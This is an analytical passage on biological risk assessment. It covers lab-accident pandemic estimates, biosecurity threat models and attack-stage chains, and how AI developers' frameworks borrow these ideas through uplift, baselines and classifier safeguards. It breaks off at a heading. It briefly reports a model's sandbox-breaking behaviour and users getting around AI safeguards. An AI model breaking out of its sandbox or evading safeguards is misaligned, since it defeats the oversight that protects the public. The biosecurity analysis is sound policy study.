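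The risk of accidents has been estimated from two records of infections in BSL-3 laboratories. A federal record of American laboratories that held select agents lists four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per cent a year for each full-time worker.

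For the chance of worldwide spread, they took a range of 5 to 60 per cent from simple models. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, then about seven billion people. The share of infected people who would die was the hardest to guess. They used 1 per cent for a much weakened virus and 60 per cent for one as deadly as H5N1 appeared to be in the people known to have caught it. Their inputs give these results:

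| | Per laboratory-year | Per full-time worker-year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that it spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% |
| Chance of starting a pandemic | 0.01% to 0.12% | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | 17 million to 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths | 1,700 to 1.9 million | 8,400 to 9.6 million |

The published article gives the deaths in a pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion, which doesn't match its own inputs. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because the article's lowest estimate, 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, requires a pandemic that kills about 20 million people. The other published results are close to those in the table.

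Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and explained why it might be too high or too low. Laboratories that do this work often take more precautions than an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, while the four infections come only from BSL-3, so the true BSL-3 rate would be higher.

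### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, objected in a January 2015 letter, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that the general accident record didn't describe his laboratory. His staff handled the virus through gloves fixed to airtight boxes, rather than at the open-fronted cabinets used in an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory. They worked in pairs when handling animals and were vaccinated against H5N1. After any possible exposure they would take an antiviral drug and go into quarantine.

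He started from a much lower infection rate and reduced the risk for each precaution. The table compares his inputs with the rate of 1 per cent per worker-year used by Lipsitch and Inglesby.

| Input | Fouchier's figure | How much it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Infections in general | Below 1 per 70,000 worker-years | 700 times |
| Airtight boxes, training and other extra precautions | Assumed to be at least tenfold | 10 times |
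| Vaccination | Prevents 65% of infections | About 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs | Prevent 80% of infections | 5 times |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | Assumed to be a hundredfold | 100 times |
| Quarantine | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none | 100 times |
| Virus less transmissible than pandemic influenza | Half as transmissible | 2 times |
| All of these together | | 2 billion times |

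The first four inputs reduce the chance of an infection to one in 10 million per worker-year. The last three reduce the 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Multiplying the two gives at most three chances in a trillion per worker-year of an infection that spreads to others. For the ten people with access to the laboratory, Fouchier concluded that this would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

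He didn't calculate expected deaths. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, his figures would give about 0.005 expected deaths per worker-year, compared with 9.6 million at the top of the other range.

### Where the two billion comes from

Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000. The different infection rates account for another factor of 700, and the other three inputs together account for a factor of about 29.

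Fouchier used a lower infection rate because none of the infections in the federal record involved a virus. But Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) pointed out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that even with no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent. That is not much below their original 0.2 per cent.

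Leaving out the bacterial infections explains only a factor of four out of the 700. The remaining factor of 175 comes from using a different record and denominator. The 70,000 worker-years count everyone with permission to enter a laboratory that held select agents, including someone who went in twice a year. NIAID counted hours of actual work in BSL-3 laboratories, which is a better measure of how long people were at risk. However, its rate rests on only three infections, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8 per cent. The record also ends in 2003, so it may not reflect later improvements.

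The evidence that extra precautions reduce the risk tenfold is weaker. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each precaution works. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor arbitrary, though they agreed that the precautions justified some reduction. They also said that the reductions for vaccines and drugs involved double counting. Many of the workers in the BSL-3 record already had such protection, so some of the recorded infections had occurred in spite of it.

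They objected more specifically to the claim that vaccinated and treated staff would shed a hundred times less virus. From clinical studies, they estimated that staff would shed five to eight times less, if someone noticed the exposure in time and the drug worked on the altered virus.

Quarantine also works only if someone notices the exposure. Suppose staff miss one exposure in ten, and quarantine cuts the risk of spread a hundredfold in the other nine. The overall risk falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 of its original level, about a ninefold reduction. Antiviral drugs would fail in the same missed cases, because staff would not know to give them. Multiplying the two reductions assumes they are independent, but they are likely to fail together.

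Laboratory infections have often occurred without a known accident, although Fouchier thought his own staff were unlikely to miss an exposure because they monitored the equipment electronically and by eye. In three incidents at CDC in 2014, infectious material left high containment because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or, in the case of an influenza sample, didn't know that a more dangerous strain had contaminated it. Airtight boxes in the first laboratory don't protect people in the next one, who may be unvaccinated and have no reason to quarantine.

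A compromise calculation shows how much depends on these inputs. It starts with 1 per cent per worker-year and applies Fouchier's tenfold reduction for precautions and his halving of transmissibility. It then applies an eightfold reduction for lower shedding and a ninefold one for quarantine, with no further reduction for vaccines and drugs. The resulting chance of starting a pandemic is between one in 2.9 million and one in 240,000 per worker-year. At the upper end, a team of ten full-time workers would cause one pandemic every 24,000 years on average. With the same range of deaths as before, the risk still amounts to between 6 and almost 7,000 expected deaths per worker-year. This is not an estimate of the real risk, because the figure of one missed exposure in ten is invented.

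### How bad the pandemic would be

The two sides also disagreed about the consequences. Fouchier thought a virus adapted to ferrets would be unlikely to spread as well between people. He also thought the 60 per cent death rate was far too high, because people with mild H5N1 infections rarely see a doctor or get tested. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many missed mild cases, although they didn't regard the question as settled. They also pointed out that Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

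If results in ferrets don't reliably predict effects in people, the research is less risky but also less useful for predicting pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a hypothetical example in which a quarter of the viruses from ferret experiments are dangerous to people. The risk is then a quarter of their original estimate, which is still very high, but health officials who used the experiments to decide which wild viruses to worry about would be misled three times out of four. Fouchier replied that scientists can still learn about basic biology from ferrets, as they do from laboratory mice. That is a fair defence of the experiments as basic science, but a weaker defence of their value as a warning system.

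Fouchier also noted that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every thirty years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This may well be true, but the laboratory risk adds to the natural one and is worth taking only if the research brings enough benefit, for instance by making natural pandemics less harmful. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted funders to compare that benefit with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, such as in vaccine development. In their view, the possibility of unexpected discoveries doesn't justify the risk, because safer research can produce them too.

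### Gryphon's comparison

During the funding pause, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out a risk-benefit assessment for the US government's review. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had first recommended how to design the assessment (NSABB, 2016). *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a presentation by Gryphon's principal investigator, describes an eight-month study of modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses (Casagrande, 2016). The study assessed the risk of accidents quantitatively and the risk of deliberate misuse semi-quantitatively, and examined the benefits separately.

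Gryphon asked how much riskier work on a modified virus is than work on the natural, or wild-type, virus. In the terms of the earlier calculation, this is a ratio:

change in risk = (i₂ × s₂ × d₂) / (i₁ × s₁ × d₁)

Here i is the chance of a laboratory infection, s is the chance that it spreads worldwide and d is the number of deaths if it does. The subscript 2 refers to the modified virus and 1 to the wild type. If the same people handle both viruses with the same precautions, i₁ and i₂ should be about equal and cancel out.

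If a modification raises the chance of worldwide spread from 5 to 20 per cent, and a pandemic would kill 17 million people either way, the risk becomes four times as high. Expected deaths per worker-year rise from about 8,400 to about 34,000 if the infection rate is 1 per cent per worker-year, and from about 0.08 to about 0.34 if it is Fouchier's one in 10 million. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier could therefore all agree that the modification quadruples the risk, even if they disagree about how often people catch viruses in laboratories.

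The infection rates don't cancel out if the modification makes the vaccine or the antiviral drug less effective, because staff would then be more likely to catch the modified virus. The ratio also depends on the virus chosen for comparison. In a second presentation in February 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic strain as the comparison. A modified virus that looked much riskier than an ordinary seasonal strain might look only slightly riskier than the 1918 strain.

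Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report, which was about a thousand pages long. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to comment on it. His *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* covers only the chapter on accidents and relies largely on Gryphon's own numbers.

A funding body that already accepts work on the wild-type virus can use a ratio to decide whether a modification adds too much risk. But to judge whether the original work was safe enough, it needs an absolute infection rate, and the three infections at NIAID are a small sample from which to calculate one.

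## How the risk of deliberate misuse is assessed

In a safety assessment, likelihood is the chance of an exposure or release, but in WHO's definition for biosecurity it depends on an actor, a tactic and a vulnerability. A thief, for example, may wait until the guard has gone home, whereas the guard's absence doesn't make a worn seal more likely to fail.

For example, an employee with debts (the actor) might sign out a vial on a pretext (the tactic) from a store whose records nobody checks (the vulnerability). The definition combines the chance that he tries with the chance that he succeeds if he tries. Weekly inventory checks make success less likely, and may also deter him from trying or send him to another laboratory with laxer records.

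WHO says that assessors might disregard likelihood and consider mainly the consequences. This is reasonable because biological attacks have been rare, which leaves little data on their frequency. Balicer notes in *Introduction to Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that analysts have at least some data on agents and targets, but a quantitative assessment would also need data on what terrorists intend and how often they attack. WHO acknowledges that intentions are hard to see even inside one laboratory. An attacker who learns about a new defence can also change plans, which makes past frequencies even less useful.

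But under Kaplan and Garrick's definitions, an assessment that lists scenarios and their damage without probabilities describes a hazard rather than a risk. It gives a deadly virus the same rating in a guarded vault as on an open shelf. A laboratory can use such a rating to decide what to protect, but not to check whether the protection works.

### WHO's template

WHO's *Biosecurity risk assessment template* has the same five steps as the safety assessment but different questions. The people involved sign a confidentiality declaration before starting, which makes sense because the finished document will list the laboratory's weak points. WHO also wants as little overlap as possible between the people who do high-consequence research and the people who assess it.

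The assessors then gather information about the laboratory's materials, staff, building, inventory and computers. They ask who has access, which equipment is connected to the internet and what the laboratory has already published. The questions about staff cover stress, dismissals, jealousy, debt and drug abuse. For each area, the assessors describe incidents that could happen, and later consider how, where and through whom each one could happen.

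The template rates the initial risk entirely by consequences, from very low if they are negligible to very high if they are serious. If the rating is high, the laboratory must add controls before the work begins. If it is very high, the laboratory should also consider alternatives to the work.

The ratings for residual risk are less consistent. "Very low" and "low" depend on how likely harm is, "medium" and "high" depend on how bad it would be, and "very high" depends on both. Suppose the theft of a certain virus would have major consequences, and the laboratory installs a better lock. Under the template, one assessor could lower the rating from high to low because a theft is now unlikely, while another could leave it at high because a stolen virus would be just as harmful. A laboratory can avoid this problem by recording likelihood and consequences separately, even if it can only describe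 likelihood roughly.

Some measures reduce the consequences of a theft, even by someone the assessors did not anticipate. WHO suggests using weakened or inactivated organisms, working on a smaller scale, or replacing an experiment with computer analysis. A laboratory can also divide a project among independent teams so that fewer people know all of it.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies have often put likelihood back in with a formula:

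risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. If a store has a 20 per cent chance of an attempted theft this year, half of such attempts would succeed, and a theft would cause 100 units of harm, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units.

Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. To see how much this can matter, suppose that store A has a guard in half of all weeks. An attempted theft would succeed 10 per cent of the time with the guard there and 90 per cent without him, so the store's average vulnerability is 50 per cent. Store B has no guard but a better door, and its vulnerability is always 60 per cent. Each store has a 20 per cent chance of an attempted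 theft in an average week, and a theft would do the same harm at either store.

The formula gives store A a 10 per cent chance of a successful theft each week and store B a 12 per cent chance, so a manager would fix store B first. But if store A's thief comes only when the guard is away, which is half the weeks, the chance of an attempt in those weeks is 40 per cent. An attempt made while the guard is away has a 90 per cent chance of success, so the real chance of a successful theft each week is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 per cent. The formula ranks the stores in the wrong order because it leaves out the link between the thief's timing and the guard's absence.

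Cox also objects that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous, that risks calculated this way can't simply be added, and that a defender can't work out from the scores how best to spend a budget. For example, a thief who needs only one vial might rob either of two stores but not both, and protecting one may send him to the other.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) nevertheless calls threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking down risk. This is compatible with much of Cox's criticism, because the review describes risk as a function of the three, which need not be their product, so an assessor can consider all three without multiplying them.

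### The Homeland Security assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats to the United States every two years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains that DHS took the method from nuclear reactor safety, where engineers trace how one failure can lead to another.

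The assessment covered 28 agents and divided an attack into 17 stages, from a group's decision to attack to the detection of the event. Twelve stages represented the attacker's choices, and five were chances for the authorities to intervene or detect the attack. Each stage had several possible outcomes, and experts estimated the probability of each outcome. Each path through the stages was a scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gave the scenario's probability. The number of scenarios varied by agent, with 1,184 for one and 192,928 for another.

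DHS then ranked the agents by expected deaths, but scaled the results so that they added up to 1. A reader could see that one agent scored ten times as high as another, but not whether the expected deaths were 10 and 1 or 10,000 and 1,000. DHS didn't publish the scaling factor, so even its reviewers couldn't recover the original figures.

A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment at DHS's request and in 2008 advised against basing decisions on it until DHS had corrected it. The committee found mathematical errors and disease models that needed data nobody had. It also thought DHS had made the experts' task needlessly hard by asking for a range of possible probabilities at each stage. If an expert thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, using 20 per cent gives the same expected deaths. The range shows how unsure the expert is, which Kaplan and Garrick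 would have wanted to know, but it does not change a ranking by expected deaths.

The National Research Council's most fundamental objection was that the Department of Homeland Security had treated a terrorist's decisions as random events, like earthquakes. The Council wanted the analysis to calculate the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action, instead of having experts supply it at the start.

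Suppose an attacker has ten possible plans. One would kill 1,000 people, and the other nine would kill 10 each. If he chose at random, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 109. If he wants to kill as many people as possible and knows which plan would do so, the expected number is 1,000. Experts could correct for this by giving the worst plan a probability close to 1, but they would first have to work out what he wants and knows. The committee thought this analysis was missing.

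In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), five members of the committee, including Parnell and Borio, argue that multiplying many small probabilities makes any threat look negligible. They write that if DHS had assessed the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance, the small probabilities of that target and that weapon would have made the risk seem insignificant.

This argument is only partly right. Any precisely described scenario is unlikely, but there are a great many of them, and a complete tree adds up their risks, so splitting one branch into ten smaller ones doesn't change the total. The method gives misleading results when probabilities are assigned as if the attacker had no preference among the branches, or when someone looks at one branch and ignores the rest.

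DHS promised to adopt, in later editions, all recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable", but DHS itself would decide which ones qualified. Parnell and colleagues write that the 2008 edition was refined, but not in ways that would have changed the committee's assessment.

The committee proposed three kinds of model to replace those that treat the attacker's choices as random. In one, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and picks his best remaining plan, and the defender then limits the damage. Cox favours a similar method, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. These models are better suited to an attacker who watches and adapts, but they need a good account of what he wants and knows, and they may overestimate his skill.

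### A chain of stages

A much simpler version of the department's tree has one path through five general stages: intent, knowledge, material, production and release. An attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through all of them. The probability is

P(success) = P(I) × P(K | I) × P(M | I, K) × P(D | I, K, M) × P(R | I, K, M, D)

I stands for intent, K for knowledge, M for material, D for production and R for release. The vertical bar means "given", so P(M | I, K) is the chance that someone with the intent and the knowledge obtains the material. The numbers in this table are invented.

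| Stage | Chance of getting through it, given the earlier stages | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Already present | 1,000 |
| Knowledge | 0.5 | 500 |
| Material | 0.2 | 100 |
| Production | 0.1 | 10 |
| Release | 0.5 | 5 |

Someone with the intent therefore has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If ten people in a country form the intent each year, there will be one successful attack every 20 years on average. Halving the chance at any one stage halves the total if the others stay the same, so a defender can work on whichever stage is easiest to obstruct. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses such sequences to look for points where policy could interrupt an attack or an accident.

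It is easy to overlook that the formula uses the probability of passing each stage given success at the earlier ones. Suppose that 100 people attempt two difficult stages. Ten are trained and have a 90 per cent chance at each stage, while the other ninety have a 1 per cent chance. About eight people will pass both stages, nearly all of them trained, because most of the people who reach the second stage are trained. Multiplying the average chance at each stage, which is 9.9 per cent, would predict only about one. An assessor who multiplies averages for the whole population will therefore underestimate the risk from experts.

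The chain model also assumes that the attacker has only one route. Suppose the 20 per cent chance of obtaining material comes from one source, and a second source offers a 15 per cent chance. A new control then cuts the chance at the first source to 2 per cent.

| Attacker | Chance of success before the control | After the control | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the first source | 0.5% | 0.05% | 90% |
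| Uses whichever source is better | 0.5% | 0.375% | 25% |
| Can try both | 0.8% | 0.42% | 48% |

The last row assumes that the two attempts are independent. The control helps in every case, but it helps much less when the attacker can go elsewhere. Being able to try again has a similar effect, since a 10 per cent chance of success at a stage becomes 41 per cent over five independent attempts.

Switching routes takes an attacker time and money, and each new attempt is another chance to catch them. An attacker can't avoid a control by switching routes if it is at a stage that every route must pass through. The chain model is therefore still useful for finding such stages, but the reduction in risk it predicts is a maximum if the attacker has alternatives.

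Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an attacker can spoil a defender's calculation without learning anything about the defence. They were replying to analysts who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and estimating that of an engineering failure. In their example, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both plans to 200,000. If the attacker can't learn more, he will choose plan B. If he can find out in advance whether plan B would work, he will switch to plan A when it wouldn't. Their figures lead to these expected deaths:

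| Defence | Attacker can't test either plan | Attacker can test plan B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on plan B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between both plans | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence differs between the two columns, even though the defender has the same information in both. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad across everything the attacker might know. Here that is the split defence, whose worst result is 144,000 deaths, compared with 180,000.

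The chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent when the attacker can test both plans, the same as when he can test only plan B and higher than the 60 per cent when he can test neither. The claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans is therefore overstated. There would be fewer attacks, because he would call off the attack if neither plan would work, but the cancelled attacks would have failed anyway.

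Publishing a risk ranking can change the risks it ranks, because attackers may read it. An attacker might avoid the plans that experts rank as most likely, expecting them to be well defended, or might take the ranking as advice and choose one of them. DHS originally classified its 2006 assessment as secret, which reduces this problem but doesn't stop an attacker from doing his own research.

### What past programmes suggest

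Models of intelligent adversaries tend to assume that attackers are competent, but many past attackers were not. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to develop biological weapons in the early 1990s. Its biological attacks aren't known to have made anyone ill, and the anthrax bacteria it released in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. The sect also worked on chemical weapons, and in March 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway.

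Aum Shinrikyo is often cited as evidence that biological weapons are harder to make than they look. But the sect also made chemical weapons. An analyst who assessed only its biological work would have been right to expect failure, but would have missed the danger the sect posed.

A less ambitious group had more success. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon infected restaurant customers with *Salmonella*, hoping to influence a local election. They made 751 people ill, and nobody died. The chance of success therefore depends a good deal on the attacker's goal.

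Governments have done far more. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the United States ran its own until President Nixon ended it in 1969. These programmes show that large biological weapons efforts are possible, but the governments had decades and large budgets, and they did not have to hide the work from their own police.

One explanation for the gap between governments and small groups is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. A baker can publish her recipe, but a beginner who follows it may still not know when the dough feels right. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even state weapons programmes had trouble reproducing results from documents, and that progress depended on experienced people working together under good management. A small secret group would find it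 hard to recruit such people, and secrecy would make it harder for its members to learn from one another. If she is right, published information helps a beginner less than many people fear.

The argument that tacit knowledge limits misuse is weaker for someone who already has the skill. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, as the FBI concluded, he had spent years acquiring that skill at work. Tacit knowledge can also matter less when manufacturers turn a difficult procedure into a kit or a company offers it as a service. Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems can supply some of the missing skill.

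There are also too few cases to support much confidence. If five capable groups had tried to cause mass casualties and all had failed, that record would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of success as high as 45 per cent for each group. The number of attempts is also uncertain, because the public record may omit groups that gave up early or that the police stopped quietly.

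The record supports paying attention to people as well as technology. In May 2006 testimony quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the director of the US National Counterproliferation Center said that the key questions were about the intentions and capabilities of actual adversaries. He warned that focusing on technology alone could lead people to speculate about nightmare scenarios "not grounded in reality". This advice is sound for known groups but offers little help with individuals who have not been identified.

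### Asking experts

When there are few events to count, analysts often ask experts to estimate probabilities. Boddie, Watson and colleagues used the Delphi method for *Assessing the bioweapons threat* (2015). In this method, participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The study asked 59 experts how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years. The average answer was about 58 per cent, but individual answers were spread over most of the scale.

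No such attack is publicly known to have happened in the following decade. This counts against anyone who was nearly certain of an attack, but it doesn't refute the average estimate of 58 per cent, which left a 42 per cent chance of no attack.

An average also conceals disagreement. If half of a group puts the risk at 10 per cent and the other half at 90 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, which nobody in the group believes. Knowing why they differ would be more useful. Some may expect terrorists to overcome the technical difficulties, while others may doubt that many terrorists want to try. These beliefs justify different policies even if they lead to the same estimate.

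Experts have a poor record of forecasting political conflict in general, and those who study biological attacks get almost no feedback to help them improve. Unlike weather forecasters, who can check their forecasts every day, they might work for a whole career without learning whether their estimates were ten times too high. Eliciting their estimates is still worthwhile, because officials who must set a budget will otherwise rely on their own unwritten guesses.

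### Different attackers at different stages

The risk of deliberate misuse is easier to assess for particular kinds of attacker. On 18 August 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published a strategy against AI-enabled biological weapons. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND assessed what various types of actor could do at each step before an attack, from the idea to a finished weapon, and then considered how nine protective measures could obstruct those steps.

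Assessing each type of actor separately avoids the mistake of multiplying averages for a population that contains both beginners and experts. It also leads to different remedies for each type. An individual with little money might fail because he can't get the material or information. A state can probably get around controls on these, so the proposed remedy is to deter it by raising the cost of an attack and reducing what it could expect to gain.

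The strategy in RAND (2026) is about extreme events. In an interview, its lead author, Steph Guerra, discusses pandemics at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. She gives about 7 million confirmed COVID-19 deaths, which would put the threshold at about 70 million. The estimate of 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 would raise it to 150 million. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which Guerra uses as a precedent, killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, so it might meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. A strategy for events on this scale may give less weight to attacks like the anthrax letters, which are much smaller but have happened.

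Guerra argues for several layers of protection because someone could get around any one of them. If nine layers each stopped half of all attackers, only one attacker in 512 would get through, provided the layers were independent, which is unlikely. A state laboratory that makes its own materials, for example, would avoid every control on suppliers. Fouchier's influenza calculation had a similar weakness, because several of his precautions would fail together if nobody noticed an exposure.

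Homeland Security Newswire also reports a proposal to combine warning signs. Someone might put questions to several AI models and buy from several suppliers, so that no single developer or supplier sees enough to be concerned. According to the proposal, combining the signs requires a central system for sharing information, which no organisation could provide alone.

A system that monitors researchers for signs of a planned attack would have to cope with how rare attackers are. If it monitored a million honest researchers and ten people planning an attack, and flagged all ten along with one in a thousand of the honest researchers, it would produce 1,010 warnings, about 99 per cent of them false. Investigators could perhaps check a thousand people discreetly, but not the 100,000 that the system would produce if it flagged one researcher in ten. Combining signs from several sources is valuable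 mainly if it reduces false alarms.

Guerra suggests tiered access to biological data, so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that restricting public data could slow research. Tiered access should work best against outsiders with few resources. It does much less to stop a legitimate scientist with bad intentions, who would have access to those datasets.

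### Reviewing dual-use research

Assessors of dual-use research have to judge what an unknown person might do with results that don't yet exist. WHO uses the term "high-consequence research" for well-intentioned work that could do serious harm through the materials, techniques or knowledge it uses or produces.

WHO's template has a decision tree for identifying the risk of deliberate misuse. Researchers first say whether they will grow, create or modify a biological agent. They then consider whether it could have worrying properties, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and whether its release could endanger people, animals, plants or national security. Finally, they say whether anyone could misuse the knowledge, technology or products.

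Someone could misuse almost any knowledge of how diseases work, so the question about misuse is too broad to separate projects by itself. The questions about the agent's properties do more to separate them. However, they may miss work that involves no organism, such as a computer model, because the first question in the decision tree is about a biological agent. WHO's written definition does cover such work.

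An institutional biosafety committee reviews the project with the lead scientist and can reject it if the potential harm outweighs the expected benefit. A national regulator provides a second level of oversight. WHO also wants scientists to tell the committee about unexpected results, and wants the committee to review papers before publication. Review is more effective at the planning stage, when scientists and funders can still choose a safer experiment, than after the work is done, when several people already know the results.

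The United States has relied more on lists. Its policies of 2012 and 2014 covered seven types of experiment on 15 agents and toxins. This made them easy to apply, but research could easily fall outside them. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace both these policies and separate 2017 rules for research on potential pandemic pathogens. Category 1 of the new policy covered specified types of experiment on a much longer list of agents. Category 2 covered work that could reasonably be expected to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and it required an additional review by the federal department funding the work.

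The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for its revision or replacement within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and to end funding for such research in countries of concern, including China. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so scientists unsure whether the suspension applied to their work could rely only on the order's general definition.

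## How AI frameworks are built from these concepts

An AI developer, like a committee that reviews dual-use research, has to judge what an unknown person might do with something useful before that person has it. Since 2023 the leading developers have published frameworks for making this judgement, and governments and research institutes have written others. The frameworks take most of their ideas from laboratory safety and security, usually under new names.

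### The old concepts under new names

| Older concept | AI counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Dangerous capability | A model can guide someone through dangerous laboratory work |
| Threat | Actor profile | A science graduate who wants to cause mass harm |
| Vulnerability | Weakened barrier | The graduate no longer needs an experienced colleague |
| Control | Safeguard | Software that blocks dangerous answers |
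| Residual risk | Release decision | The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Of these concepts, hazard fits AI models least well. A vial of anthrax can infect someone who merely opens it, but a chatbot causes biological harm only when somebody acts on its answers. A model can also turn an angry person who could never have made a weapon into a threat by supplying the missing ability, whereas a stolen vial doesn't make the thief more skilful.

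Vulnerabilities arise both outside and inside the company that develops a model. Outside it, a barrier such as the need for an experienced colleague may weaken because the model can do part of the colleague's job. Inside it, the safeguards may have flaws that let a determined user get a dangerous answer. The company can repair its safeguards, but it can't restore the need for the colleague once capable models are widely available.

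On its policy page, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes plans for four layers of safeguards: limits on who gets access, classifiers (models that check questions and answers as they pass), slower checks on completed answers, and a procedure for repairs when somebody gets around the other three. Developers also guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without these safeguards.

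To decide whether to release a model, a developer also needs a standard for how much residual risk is acceptable. As in a laboratory, the organisation mostly sets that standard itself. Residual risk can also differ between two releases of the same model. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Life science organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

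Safeguards reduce risk only where they operate, so a risk assessment has to be revised when a gap in them is found. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had no biological classifiers on its exchanges with contractors for eleven months, and that it later downgraded its February verdict on the risk.

### Uplift and its baseline

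Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system compared with what that person could do without it. It is a counterfactual difference, because the same person can't both have and not have the model:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

The baseline is whatever the person would have used instead of the new model. In an invented example, a beginner has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task with the new model.

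| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 28 points |
| Internet | 12% | 18 points |
| Internet and the best AI models of 2023 | 16% | 14 points |
| Internet and the developer's previous model | 27% | 3 points |

All four answers are correct. A developer that wanted a reassuring figure could choose the last answer at every release. If each model adds three points to the one before, ten releases add thirty points, even though no single release looks alarming.

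A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's framework compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 for its threshold on novel weapons. But a fixed baseline tracks overall progress in AI, and is a poor measure of what a particular release adds. If a rival's free model already gives the beginner a 29 per cent chance, withholding the new model prevents very little. A developer therefore needs the fixed baseline to decide whether models of this kind require safeguards, and the recent baseline to judge what difference its own release makes.

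Some definitions of capability uplift omit the baseline. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines it as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. Under that definition, a model that did no more than a good textbook could still provide uplift. Comparison with a baseline makes the term useful for assessing risk.

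The size of the uplift also depends on who is using the model and on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent and a state laboratory's from 60 to 66 per cent. The beginner has the larger uplift as a ratio (10 against 1.1), but the state laboratory has the larger uplift in percentage points (6 against 0.9). Chan and colleagues make the same point without numbers, and want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user. They treat insiders separately because an employee with access to a laboratory can bypass its checks, and the model's own safeguards then matter less.

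### Language models and biological design tools

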